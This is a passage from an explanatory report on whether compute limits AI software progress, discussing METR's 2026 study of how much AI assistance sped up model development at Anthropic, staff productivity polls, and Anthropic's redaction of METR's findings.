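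Better data is a more practical answer. A company might make a model much better by building better practice tasks for it, without a larger training run. How far this could go is unclear, because good data may also help large models by a different factor than small ones. Ho concludes that compute will probably be a strong limit on software progress but not an absolute one. His main evidence that software gains depend on scale is the small-scale experiment by Gundlach and colleagues.

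### Faster research at Anthropic

By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research, so outsiders could see what happens when a company gets much more research labour. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The company gave them data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let them interview its researchers.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate that is also very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled with AI's help, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier pace without it. Anthropic's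 researchers were using the models mostly as assistants. METR warned that it may have overstated the improvement because it measured tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. But training compute may still have been growing at its usual rate, so the models might not have improved as quickly on a fixed set of machines.

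In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If research compute had stayed fixed and the formula above applied, 12 times as much labour would raise research effort 1.8-fold with σ at 0.5, and 3.5-fold with σ at 1. A doubled pace would then suggest that compute was limiting the researchers. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and a faster worker doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Research compute may also have grown.

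Outsiders can't settle this from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish its conclusion that it saw no sign of a major limit in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it said its view had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

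METR's figure of 80% covers all of AI's contribution, including the work of the chips that run the assistants. A human researcher needs a computer mainly to test ideas, but an AI researcher also needs one to come up with them. A company that replaces people with copies of a model therefore uses more hardware to find its software, even if its experiments stay the same size.
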